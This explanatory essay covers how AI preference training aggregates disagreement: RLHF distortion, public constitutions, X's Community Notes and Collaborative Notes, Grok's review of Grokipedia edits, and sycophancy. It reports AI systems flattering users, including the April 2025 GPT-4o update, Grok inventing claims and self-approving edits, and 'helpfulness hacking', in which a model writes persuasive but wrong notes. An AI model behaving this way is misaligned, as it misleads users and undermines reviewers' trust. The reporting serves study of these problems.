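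A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote, rather than scoring each answer. In the example with A, B and C, that means always giving A. Ordinary RLHF has a worse guarantee. If training can change the model freely, RLHF's distortion is above the limit but at most the limit squared, which is 5.5 when β is 4.6.

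Developers normally keep preference tuning from moving a model far from its starting point, and under that constraint the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. To illustrate Gölz and colleagues' argument, suppose 96% of users value answer Z at 1, X at 0.22 and Y at 0, while the other 4% value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. Nearly all the comparisons are of X or Y with Z. X beats Z 4.6% of the time, and Y beats Z 4.9% of the time because the minority votes for Y so consistently. The reward model therefore scores Y above X. If the original model hardly ever produces Z, and training has to stay close to the original, RLHF can effectively select only X or Y. It selects Y, which is worth 0.04 to the average user, although X is worth 0.21.

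These are worst cases for a single prompt, and Gölz and colleagues did not measure how much real chat models lose. The exponential result also requires people to compare answers very different from those the original model tends to give. InstructGPT's contractors ranked the model's own answers, and it is still an open question how badly RLHF can do in that case. A method with a better guarantee can still give a worse result in some cases. When B averages 9.4 and A averages 6, Nash learning picks A, while Borda count picks B.

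### Predicting a range of ratings

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. One version predicts a mean and a variance, while the categorical version predicts the probability of each of several evenly spaced scores. A wide spread is a sign to the developer that something missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity, affects how people judge the answer.

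The researchers tested the idea on a dataset in which raters had followed instructions to pick the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. The combined reward models received no information about which instruction applied to each comparison. They then used jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, and counted how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one.

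| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on which answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, both, using the low end of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range roughly halved the rate of harmful choices compared with an ordinary model, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. The method also detected that the data combined different sets. In the categorical version, the answers themselves explained 0.41 of the variation in scores with the combined data, compared with 0.63 and 0.53 with the separate sets.

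Using the low end of the range treats disagreement as a sign of danger, which suits requests for harmful help but suits questions of taste much less well. Some people will dislike any distinctive answer, so this rule favours answers that nobody minds. The spread also shows only that people disagree, not who holds which view, which a developer needs to know to give different people different answers.

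### Protecting the worst-off group

Some methods group users with similar preferences, train a reward model for each group, and rank each answer by the lowest score any group gives it. Choosing the top-ranked answer prevents a large majority from ignoring a minority, as in the Pell Grant example, but it can leave everyone else much worse off. Suppose 95% of users score one answer 9 and the rest score it 4, while everyone scores another answer 5. The first answer has the higher average, 8.75 against 5, but this rule picks the second, so 95% of users lose 4 points each and 5% gain 1.

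How the developer divides people into groups also matters a great deal, because any group it recognises, however small, can block an answer. Scores are hard to compare between groups, because Bradley–Terry scores are only relative and the developer has to assume that a score of 4 means the same thing to both groups. The method also needs several comparisons from each user. Gölz and colleagues point out that anonymous users cannot be sorted into groups if each one makes only a single comparison.

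### Separate answers for different groups

If half the users want one answer and half want another, any single policy gives people what they want half the time on average, but a system that knows who is asking can satisfy everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that trains one model to vary its answers according to the user's groups, using one comparison per user. Groups can overlap, since someone may be a student, a nurse and a Spanish speaker, and training a separate model for every combination of 20 groups would take over a million models. Their method instead keeps a mix of answers for each group, combines the mixes of the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after that user's comparison. With enough data, every group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole.

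In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the method gave the worst-served group an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. The group therefore got about 93% of the value that the best fixed mix could have given it, up from about 78%. Groups whose members mostly share a favourite gain the most. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, the method cannot beat the general limit.

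The developer has to name the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to, which reduces users' privacy and risks giving them answers that fit a stereotype. The guarantee also requires more data for smaller groups. For a group that makes up 1% of users, it takes about 100 times as many comparisons in total as it would for the whole population. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies an alternative without named groups, in which a model infers a new person's preferences from a few of their choices. This relies less on stereotypes, but the system needs those choices first.

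### Asking the public for principles

A developer can also ask people what rules a model should follow. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a set of written principles that an AI system uses to judge answers in place of human raters. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the public to help draft one. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes how about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative in age, gender, income and geography, voted on proposed rules or added their own on Polis, an online deliberation platform. The organisers wrote a constitution from the results and trained a model on it.

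Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, compared this model with one trained on a standard constitution. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on other tasks. This is good evidence that public involvement need not make a model worse, but it doesn't show that people who lost the vote accept the outcome. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that principles chosen by most participants would govern the model in all cases, including for users who disagree with them. Still, those users can read the principles and argue against them, which nobody can do with the weights of a reward model.

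OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's preferences with an existing document, the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave. About 1,000 participants each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal answer might be a matter of opinion. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. GPT‑5 Thinking, a reasoning model, ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

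The 80% figure describes agreement with an AI's reading of the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that it had trained this AI on data related to human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training. An average can also hide a group that mostly disagrees, and OpenAI left the differences among participants for later research.

The participants advised OpenAI but did not decide anything. Researchers and an AI system turned the largest gaps into proposed changes, and the company's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. The reviewers considered risks that a person ranking one answer would have no reason to think about, such as large-scale political persuasion. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants, and it says it is less likely to change its highest-level rules in response to public input.

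In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) later published the criteria that the participants had written and rated. The full version has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and many of them conflict. The core version keeps at most four popular, compatible criteria for each prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no religious commentary and others wanted relevant Islamic context. The core version includes neither request, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views of the participants.

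They also checked the criteria with 982 people, who ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. A little over 60% of the time, an individual preferred the answer that better met the criteria. The criteria predicted the crowd's combined ranking more accurately, putting about 75% of the pairs in the right order. The core version did about as well as the full one, but predicting the average opinion is a poor test of whether it kept the minority opinions.

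Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have continued to write their own rules. More than a dozen outsiders, including a California judge and a Vatican official, reviewed the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor and one of the reviewers, noted that Anthropic says this is not a constitution "flowing from the governed". OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, as CNA reported in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI still lists collective alignment in *Our approach to the Model Spec* as one of the ways it collects public feedback.

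Others have proposed giving the public more power. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests that 100 randomly selected Americans should choose three constitutions after three months of briefings, and that companies should have to adopt one of them to win federal contracts. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that the document records lasting disagreements. In a simulation, its revision process withstood a public made up half of bad actors, as long as 75% of the deliberating body meant well. No country or company has tested whether real participants would behave like the simulated ones.

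### One standard or several

The best argument for a single standard is that an answer can affect people other than the user. In one CoVal prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. A personal setting could give this manager the answer he or she wants, which would harm the women who applied. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) makes a similar point about basic safety rules and shared infrastructure, where a single decision has to cover everyone. A single published standard is also easier to criticise, because outsiders can compare the model's behaviour with one document instead of millions of private settings. And a model that adapts to each user's values may also adapt to each user's factual mistakes, which is a form of sycophancy.

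The argument for several standards is that a single one needlessly imposes some people's tastes on others. How formal an assistant is, or whether it mentions religion when someone asks about grief, mostly concerns the person asking. OpenAI has said that no one set of behaviours is likely to suit everybody, and that future work could define several defaults for people with different values. The argument can also be made about countries. *Living constitutions* warns that a country that builds its own model without a deliberate constitution may inherit the norms of the leading AI companies.

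The scope of each rule should therefore depend on who bears its consequences. The Model Spec already works somewhat like this. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi's review of the October 2026 version, explains that users cannot change its root-level rules but can override its user-level principles. The difficult cases are those where people disagree about whether anyone else is affected. Political persuasion is one, since a one-sided essay that is a private matter when a single student asks for it becomes a public matter when a million voters do. Public consultation would be especially useful here, but it would have to cover the rule and its wider effects, which people cannot judge by ranking four answers to one prompt.

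## Public corrections reviewed by an AI: Community Notes and Grokipedia

Two large websites already let the public correct text that an AI has written. On X, formerly Twitter, the chatbot Grok drafts short notes about misleading posts and revises them when volunteers object. Grok also writes Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia whose readers can suggest changes. Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI. A correction on either site can change only the public text, not Grok's weights, so people can see its effect. The main difference between the sites is that volunteers' ratings determine which notes X shows, while Grok alone decides what Grokipedia publishes.

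### How Community Notes scores a note

Twitter began testing Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteer contributors write notes that add context to posts, and they rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Facebook, Instagram, Threads and TikTok have since introduced versions of the system.

At first, Twitter recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". A group that shared an opinion could reach that figure without convincing anybody else. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the bridging method that replaced it. It predicts the rating r that rater u will give to note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

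r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The baseline, μ, reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful. The rater term, i_u, is higher for lenient raters, so a "helpful" rating from someone who likes nearly every note has little effect. The factors f_u and f_n describe the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product is positive when the two match. The note term, i_n, is the approval that the other terms don't explain, and it is the note's score. X shows the note publicly if the score is high enough.

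The system finds the values that best fit all the ratings together, without any information about anyone's politics. People who have rated the same notes alike get similar viewpoint factors. On X, these factors closely follow political ideology, with negative values on the left and positive values on the right.

In a simplified example, the baseline is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and their viewpoints are −1 (left) or +1 (right).

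| Note | "Helpful" ratings from the left | "Helpful" ratings from the right | Overall approval | Viewpoint f_n | Score i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 9 | 0 of 1 | 90% | −0.5 | 0 |
| B | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 70% | −0.3 | 0.2 |

For note A, the formula predicts 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 from the left and 0.5 + 0 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 from the right. The note's viewpoint explains all of its approval, so its score is 0. The 84% rule would have recommended A and rejected B and C. In this example, a note's score is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus the baseline, so each side has the same influence however many raters it has. C scores as high as B because bridging does not require both sides to like a note equally.

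If only the nine left-leaning raters had rated note A, two explanations would fit their ratings equally well. The note might be good (a score of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0), or it might just appeal to the left (a score of 0 and a viewpoint of −0.5). The fitting procedure uses viewpoints to explain as much as it can, so it favours the second explanation until right-leaning raters have rated it too.

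In surveys of representative samples of Twitter users, notes chosen by bridging made people less likely to agree with misleading claims, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other research. Users who saw the notes on Twitter were also significantly less likely to reshare the posts. The eight researchers who reported these results all worked at Twitter. The bridging score measures approval rather than accuracy, so a note that repeats a false belief common to both sides can be chosen.

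Bridging also makes it easier for one side to block a note than to push one through. Additional left-leaning supporters would not help note A, because the left already approves of it unanimously. But if a campaign cut the right's approval of note B from 70% to 30%, its score would fall from 0.2 to 0. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) describes a note that earned helpful status in about three hours. The owner of a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers then asked subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and it lost the status after about a day. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign was responsible, but CJR found at least twenty similar appeals from that channel and another.

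### Collaborative Notes

In 2025, X let contributors build AI programs that write notes. On 5 February 2026, it introduced Collaborative Notes, which combine an AI draft with public corrections.

1. An experienced contributor, whose own notes have often earned helpful status, flags a post.
2. Grok examines the post, the replies, any pictures or video and any existing notes, checks sources and writes a draft. Automatic checks reject drafts that look like spam, aren't in English or seem inaccurate.
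3. Contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes in their own words. The scoring program needs at least five ratings.
4. The system decides whether to replace the draft, taking account of the suggestions and any new developments in the story. It replaces unhelpful notes fairly readily but sets a very high bar for changing helpful ones, unless they turn out to be inaccurate.
5. A new version starts again without ratings. The note's status locks after two weeks without changes.

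X announced that the system "decides whether the new version is a meaningful improvement", according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. An AI therefore controls the wording, but people's ratings determine whether the public sees the note.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers every collaborative note up to 5 May 2026, a total of 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to sort the written suggestions into types, and its choices agreed well with those of two human readers.

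About 40% of the suggestions challenged a claim in the note. Another 21% were about the program's rules, often just saying that the post needed no note, and 16% asked for more context. Smaller groups criticised the sources (7%), expressed a moral or political opinion (7%), objected to AI-written notes (5%) or asked for wording changes (4%). Nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing verifiable.

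Grok adopted 38% of the criticisms of sources and 31% of the changes to wording, compared with 4% of the objections to AI and about 1% of the opinions. It also adopted factual corrections and requests for context relatively often. The people who made these suggestions were mostly experienced contributors. They had made an average of 936 ratings each, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes, and 83% had earned the right to write notes themselves. Their viewpoints were also more polarised than those of the people who rated other notes.

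### Which suggestions improved the notes

The last version of a collaborative note scored significantly higher than the first, on average, and notes with seven or more versions gained more than those with two or three. Scores often fell between versions, though. Some of the average gain may not reflect better notes, because X replaces low-scoring notes more readily. If a note's first few raters were unusually harsh, the next version would probably score higher even if it was no better.

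De and colleagues looked more closely at 285 revisions in which Grok had adopted at least one suggestion. They estimated how much each kind of suggestion was associated with a change in i_n, controlling for the note's earlier score and the number of suggestions. Challenges to a claim were associated with a rise of 0.085, comments about policy with 0.086 and changes to wording with 0.081. The estimates for added context and for criticisms of sources, the kind Grok adopted so often, were positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Suggestions with links or other checkable details did no better than the rest.

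Revisions that used a suggestion from an active rater (one with an above-median number of ratings) improved by 0.037 more than others. Those that used a suggestion from a politically extreme rater (one with a viewpoint below −0.5 or above +0.5) improved by 0.034 less. Extreme raters' suggestions may help less because, under the formula, wording that pleases one side at the other's expense changes a note's viewpoint without raising its score. But these are associations in a small sample, and active raters may choose notes that are easier to fix.

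### Why so few collaborative notes reached the public

Of the collaborative notes, 1.8% reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written entirely by AI programs and 9.0% of those written by people. Counting every version as a separate note cannot explain the gap, because even if every helpful version had been on a different post, only about 3% of the posts would have had one.

De and colleagues point first to a shortage of ratings. Half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer, even counting everyone who rated any version. The median was 12 for notes by AI programs and 23 for notes by people. Collaborative notes also took longer to get a verdict. The researchers suspect that some contributors dislike working on AI text and that others feel they must write a suggestion as well as vote.

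A shortage of ratings lowers a note's score even if everyone who sees it approves. The scoring program pulls every note term towards zero with a fixed penalty, and only a large number of ratings can overcome it. In a simplified version, with viewpoints set aside,

i_n = n × d / (n + λ)

where n is the number of ratings, d is how far the average rating exceeds what the other terms predict, and λ is the strength of the penalty. If d is 0.4 and λ is 5, five ratings produce a score of 0.20 and fifty produce a score of 0.36. The value of λ is invented, but it illustrates how a note that people like can fall short simply because too few of them have rated it.

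Revising a note makes the shortage of ratings worse, because each new version starts with none. Only 41% of those who rated a first version returned for the second, and 22% rated the fifth. De and colleagues propose carrying over some of the evidence from old ratings, which the program could adjust based on how far opinion shifted among people who rated both versions. They also suggest notifying earlier raters when a note changes.

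The low success rate may partly reflect the choice of posts. About three-quarters of the posts with a collaborative note had no proposed note of any other kind, and about two-thirds of those with a helpful collaborative note had no other helpful note. Collaborative notes therefore cover many posts that other notes don't. It is still unclear whether those posts are harder to write about or attract less attention.

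### AI-written and human-written notes on the same posts

AI programs and people may have chosen different posts, so the figures of 14.1% and 9.0% don't establish that AI programs write better notes. Li and Bakker (2026) made a more careful comparison in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They built an AI program that searched the web and X, wrote notes, and published 1,614 of them between November 2025 and January 2026. They then used 108,169 ratings to compare these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

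On those posts, 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human notes reached helpful status, whereas in De and colleagues' figures the AI's notes had the higher rate. However, X lets AI programs write about a post only after enough users have flagged it, so the human notes often came first. The human notes had a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the AI's notes, so the penalty on notes with few ratings hurt the AI more.

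Individual ratings avoid that problem. Left-leaning raters and those near the political centre scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Among right-leaning raters, the difference was only about 0.01. The AI's notes did especially well on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are easy to find, but had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

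Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI's notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. Slightly more of the AI's notes reached helpful status (2.4% compared with 1.9%), but that difference could easily be due to chance. The results are good evidence that an AI can write notes that people of different politics find helpful. However, the researchers were testing their own program and measured raters' approval, not whether the notes were true.

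AI programs were already writing a growing share of the notes that X displays. According to the news site Indicator, their share of helpful notes rose from an average of 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January 2026.

### Training a model on community ratings

The same ratings could also be used to train a model's weights. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called reinforcement learning from community feedback. Tong and colleagues later used the same name for training on citations. In the proposed method, a reward model would predict how different kinds of contributor would rate a new note, and a program would calculate the note's expected score from those predictions. Training would then make the model more likely to write high-scoring notes.

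For example, suppose the baseline is 0.5 and the reward model predicts that one draft will get average ratings of 1.0 from the left and 0.3 from the right, while another will get 0.8 from each side. In the simplified calculation, the first draft has an expected score of 0.15 and the second 0.30. If left-leaning raters outnumbered right-leaning ones nine to one, a reward model trained on everyone's ratings without their viewpoints would score the first draft higher, at 0.93 to 0.80. Scoring the two sides separately prevents a one-sided group of raters from determining what the model learns.

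People would still rate every note before it appeared. Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, consider this essential because they believe the public trusts the system for its raters rather than its writers. They also warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that persuade raters but are wrong. A good writer with a search engine can make a convincing case for nearly any claim, and raters may not notice the flaws. To help raters, Li and colleagues suggest having one AI argue against a note while another defends it.

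Training might also make notes bland, since inoffensive notes are the safest way to please both sides. The proposed remedy is to reward unusual styles and approaches as well as high expected scores. Notes could also arrive faster than people can rate them. This is the most pressing of the three concerns, because the experience with Collaborative Notes shows that a shortage of ratings already keeps many AI-drafted notes from the public.

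### How Grok reviews corrections to Grokipedia

Grokipedia opened on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles and had more than six million by August 2026. Many of the first articles came largely from Wikipedia. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact found that where these articles differed from Wikipedia, the new text often lacked supporting citations or introduced misleading or opinionated claims.

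A reader who finds an error in Grokipedia can highlight the passage, describe the change and give a source. Grok reviews the suggestion, approves or rejects it, and gives reasons in a public log. In the first few months, Grok decided on half of all suggestions within about three minutes. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found that 13 people had made 42.6% of the human suggestions in their sample.

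Grok also suggests edits, which it then reviews itself. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University analysed the log for CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). By early 2026, Grok was making more than three-quarters of the suggestions. It accepted 70% of those from people and about two-thirds of its own, so it was not obviously stricter with people's suggestions. But acceptance rates don't measure whether the decisions were correct, and a model that reviews its own suggestion is likely to repeat any mistake it made when writing it. On 31 January, Grok suggested adding to the article on Musk that the Epstein files had never mentioned him, although the latest batch, released the day before, mentioned him several times.

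Some of the decisions look like sensible editing. Grok proposed adding to the article on US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host. It then rejected its own proposal, judging the refusal a minor conflict with no lasting importance.

Grok invented several articles and controversies in its Grokipedia entry about Charlie Savage, a New York Times reporter. Savage listed the errors in a blog post, and he recounts in *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* that a reader asked Grok to check the post and correct them. Grok refused, partly because the request was vague and partly because the post came from the subject of the entry, who had a motive to remove criticism.

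The reader tried again, disputing only one false claim, that a critic had accused Savage of quoting selectively from a plea agreement in an article of 30 July 2020. The reader added a government press release showing that the agreement did not exist until 19 August. Grok deleted the claim and now called the blog post reliable because it came from the subject of the article.

The second request was better and justified different treatment, but Grok's two assessments of the blog post contradict each other. The case also shows how hard it is to correct an invented event. Someone can correct a wrong date by citing the right one, but reliable sources rarely mention that an event never happened. Savage succeeded because the invented story contained an impossible date. He later got Grok to fix or remove most of the other false claims.

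### When the reviews stopped

In the summer of 2026, DiResta and Robertson noticed that some suggestions had been waiting for more than six weeks. They checked 34,519 articles with 225,496 suggested edits and found almost no decisions after about 24 April. On the article about ChatGPT, Grok had approved 12 edits submitted that day and had made no decisions since. Readers kept submitting about 216 suggestions a week to the articles in the sample, and 13,002 were waiting when the researchers published in August.

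The articles had apparently stopped changing too. The researchers compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the main text. The SpaceX article did not mention that the company had gone public in June, although several readers had suggested adding it. A flood of spam is unlikely to explain the halt, because 97% of the submissions were labelled as factual updates and Grok had been approving about three-quarters of those. The company behind Grokipedia gave no public explanation.

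Reviewing has since resumed, at least in part. ETV Bharat's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Gets A Newly Refreshed Design* (2026) reported on 1 October that the site had recently begun to incorporate edits again. A Turkish news report, Mynet's *Grokipedia aylar sonra yeniden harekete geçti*, describes a test by the technology site The Verge in which Grok accepted a suggestion to add a video game's release date, while a request for a new article went into review. Grok had rechecked the sources of the articles on Barack Obama and Musk, but it had not checked the one on Honolulu for about seven months. It is unclear whether the older suggestions ever received a decision.

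Grokipedia is still unreliable despite renewed reviewing. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, was still complaining about its errors in November, although he credited the AI with finding obscure details from around the internet.

### Who decides, what counts as evidence, and what the record shows

| | Collaborative Notes | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes and revises the text | Grok | Grok |
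| Who decides whether the public sees it | Contributors, through bridging | Grok |
| What a correction needs | A suggestion that Grok adopts, then approval from people with different viewpoints | A source and an argument that Grok accepts |
| What someone can do if Grok refuses | Rate the note as unhelpful, or write another one | Submit another suggestion |
| What outsiders can check | Versions, ratings and the scoring program | A log of suggestions and decisions |

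Most of Grok's mistakes do less damage on Community Notes than on Grokipedia, because a bad note normally stays hidden until enough people have approved it. The same rule also keeps good notes hidden. An encyclopedia could not easily copy this arrangement, since there are already too few raters for collaborative notes on 10,600 posts, and six million articles would need far more. But it could send disputed corrections to people and leave the routine ones to Grok.

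Neither system has a dependable standard of evidence. Contributors to Community Notes can approve a note for any reason, including its tone. Grokipedia asks for sources, but Grok decides which ones to trust. According to a Lawfare podcast, Wikipedia's editors maintain a public list of the sources they consider reputable, while Grokipedia sometimes cites Infowars, a site known for conspiracy theories. A public list lets people argue about a source once instead of separately for every correction.

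Wikipedia also gives people somewhere to take a dispute. Renée DiResta, one of the researchers who found the stoppage, had earlier reported errors in her own Grokipedia article, and Grok took about two weeks to fix them. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, she notes that on Wikipedia she could have posted on a public talk page, offered counter-evidence to human editors and appealed.

Community Notes has a better record of past decisions than Grokipedia. X publishes the notes, the anonymised ratings and the scoring program, so De and colleagues could recalculate the scores. X also notifies contributors when the system accepts or rejects their suggestions, so they can find the version that followed a suggestion and see how its ratings changed. Tracing a correction's effect this way is much harder once it has gone into a model's weights.

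Grokipedia's log looks similar but has proved unreliable. Each suggestion is tied to the passage the user highlighted. A mass rewrite of the site around 14 March 2026 apparently broke many of these links, and the log began to show accepted edits as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found." The Tow Center's earlier copy of the log lists ten approved edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales. The live site later showed nine of them as rejected, although the changes still appeared to be in the article. DiResta and Robertson could detect the discrepancy only because the Tow Center had kept its copy. Recording each decision permanently, and noting separately whether the passage still existed, would have avoided the problem.

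## Biases that most users share, and how repeated training compounds them

The bridging method behind Community Notes discounts approval that comes from only one side, so it doesn't correct for a preference that both sides share. Many people, whatever their politics, like to hear that they are right. If most users rate answers that agree with them a little too highly, collecting more of their ratings makes the average more precise but leaves it too high.

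Suppose 55% of people prefer a flattering answer to an honest one. In a sample of 101 comparisons, the honest answer has about a 16% chance of winning a majority by luck. If it does, a reward model trained on that sample would correctly rank it above the flattering one. With 1,001 comparisons, the chance is less than 0.1%. The Bradley–Terry gap in favour of flattery is about 0.20 at any sample size, but its margin of error falls from about 0.39 with 101 comparisons to 0.12 with 1,001 and 0.004 with a million. Extra raters remove only random error, so correlated errors limit the effective number of raters.

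Preference tuning can then turn a slight majority into a nearly uniform behaviour. In theory, the best compromise between a high reward and staying close to the original model gives each answer a new probability in proportion to

old probability × exp(r / τ)

where r is the answer's score from the reward model, and a larger τ holds the model closer to its starting point. Take a model that flatters the user 30% of the time and is honest otherwise. With a gap of 0.20 and a τ of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by about 7.4, and the model now flatters 76% of the time. With a τ of 0.05, it does so 96% of the time, although 45% of people preferred the honest answer.

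*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) states more generally that sycophancy increases if sycophantic answers are over-represented among the original model's high-scoring answers. Their average score therefore matters less than their share of the top-scoring answers. For example, if well-written flattery makes up 30% of a model's answers and 60% of its top-scoring ones, strong preference tuning will make it more common, even if clumsy flattery scores badly.

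### How people rate flattering advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied flattery in personal advice, where there is usually no fact to check. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes related work in which, in 48% of cases, models asked about a moral conflict backed whichever side the user took. That work also found that the datasets developers use for preference tuning reward this kind of flattery.

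Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, described in a 2025 preprint. In two of them, participants imagined being in somebody else's dispute and read one reply that either supported or criticised their actions in it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with one of two chatbots, both based on GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

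Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones. They also trusted the flattering AI more, and in two experiments they rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. After the live chats, those who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. Participants often called the flattering AI "objective" or "fair", so they had no reason to mark it down for bias. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it was an AI thought less of the advice, but flattery affected their judgment just as much.

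In the live chats, the difference in rated quality was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. Preference tuning can amplify even a modest preference like this if it is consistent, and this one appeared in all three experiments. It is less clear that people like flattery itself, because the alternative was an AI that disapproved of them. Some of the gap may come from a dislike of criticism, and a tactful reply that presented both sides might have scored as well as the flattering one. The researchers left out a neutral condition partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as support. They tested the 11 models between March and August 2025, so the 51% figure may not apply to later models.

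### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the training and testing in more detail.

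OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several of the changes may have contributed to the model's sycophancy, and that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting it. OpenAI also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

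Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If thumbs have 20% of the total weight, the honest answer is ahead by 0.4 points. One change raises the weight of thumbs to 30%, which leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.1. A second change of the same size, tested on its own, gives the same result. With both changes, thumbs have 40% of the weight, the flattering answer is ahead by 0.2, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

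Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the ones it required for deployment measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone than flattery. The company launched the update because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision.

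The A/B test was a particularly weak check on this update. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs ratings and by which of two answers users prefer. If users overrate agreement, they reward it during training and again during the test. The expert testers were the only check that did not depend on users' approval or on someone having decided in advance to measure the problem.

By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI had seen that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

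OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some versions early. In its first post, OpenAI said it would base training more heavily on long-term satisfaction and give users more control over the model's personality. Long-term satisfaction is a better aim than immediate approval, but it is hard to measure. Counting how often people come back would not be enough, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were keener to return to the AI that flattered them.

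This is good evidence that a thumbs reward can contribute to sycophancy in a mass product, but it doesn't show how large the contribution was. The account comes from OpenAI itself, and neither post reports results from retraining the model without one of the changes.

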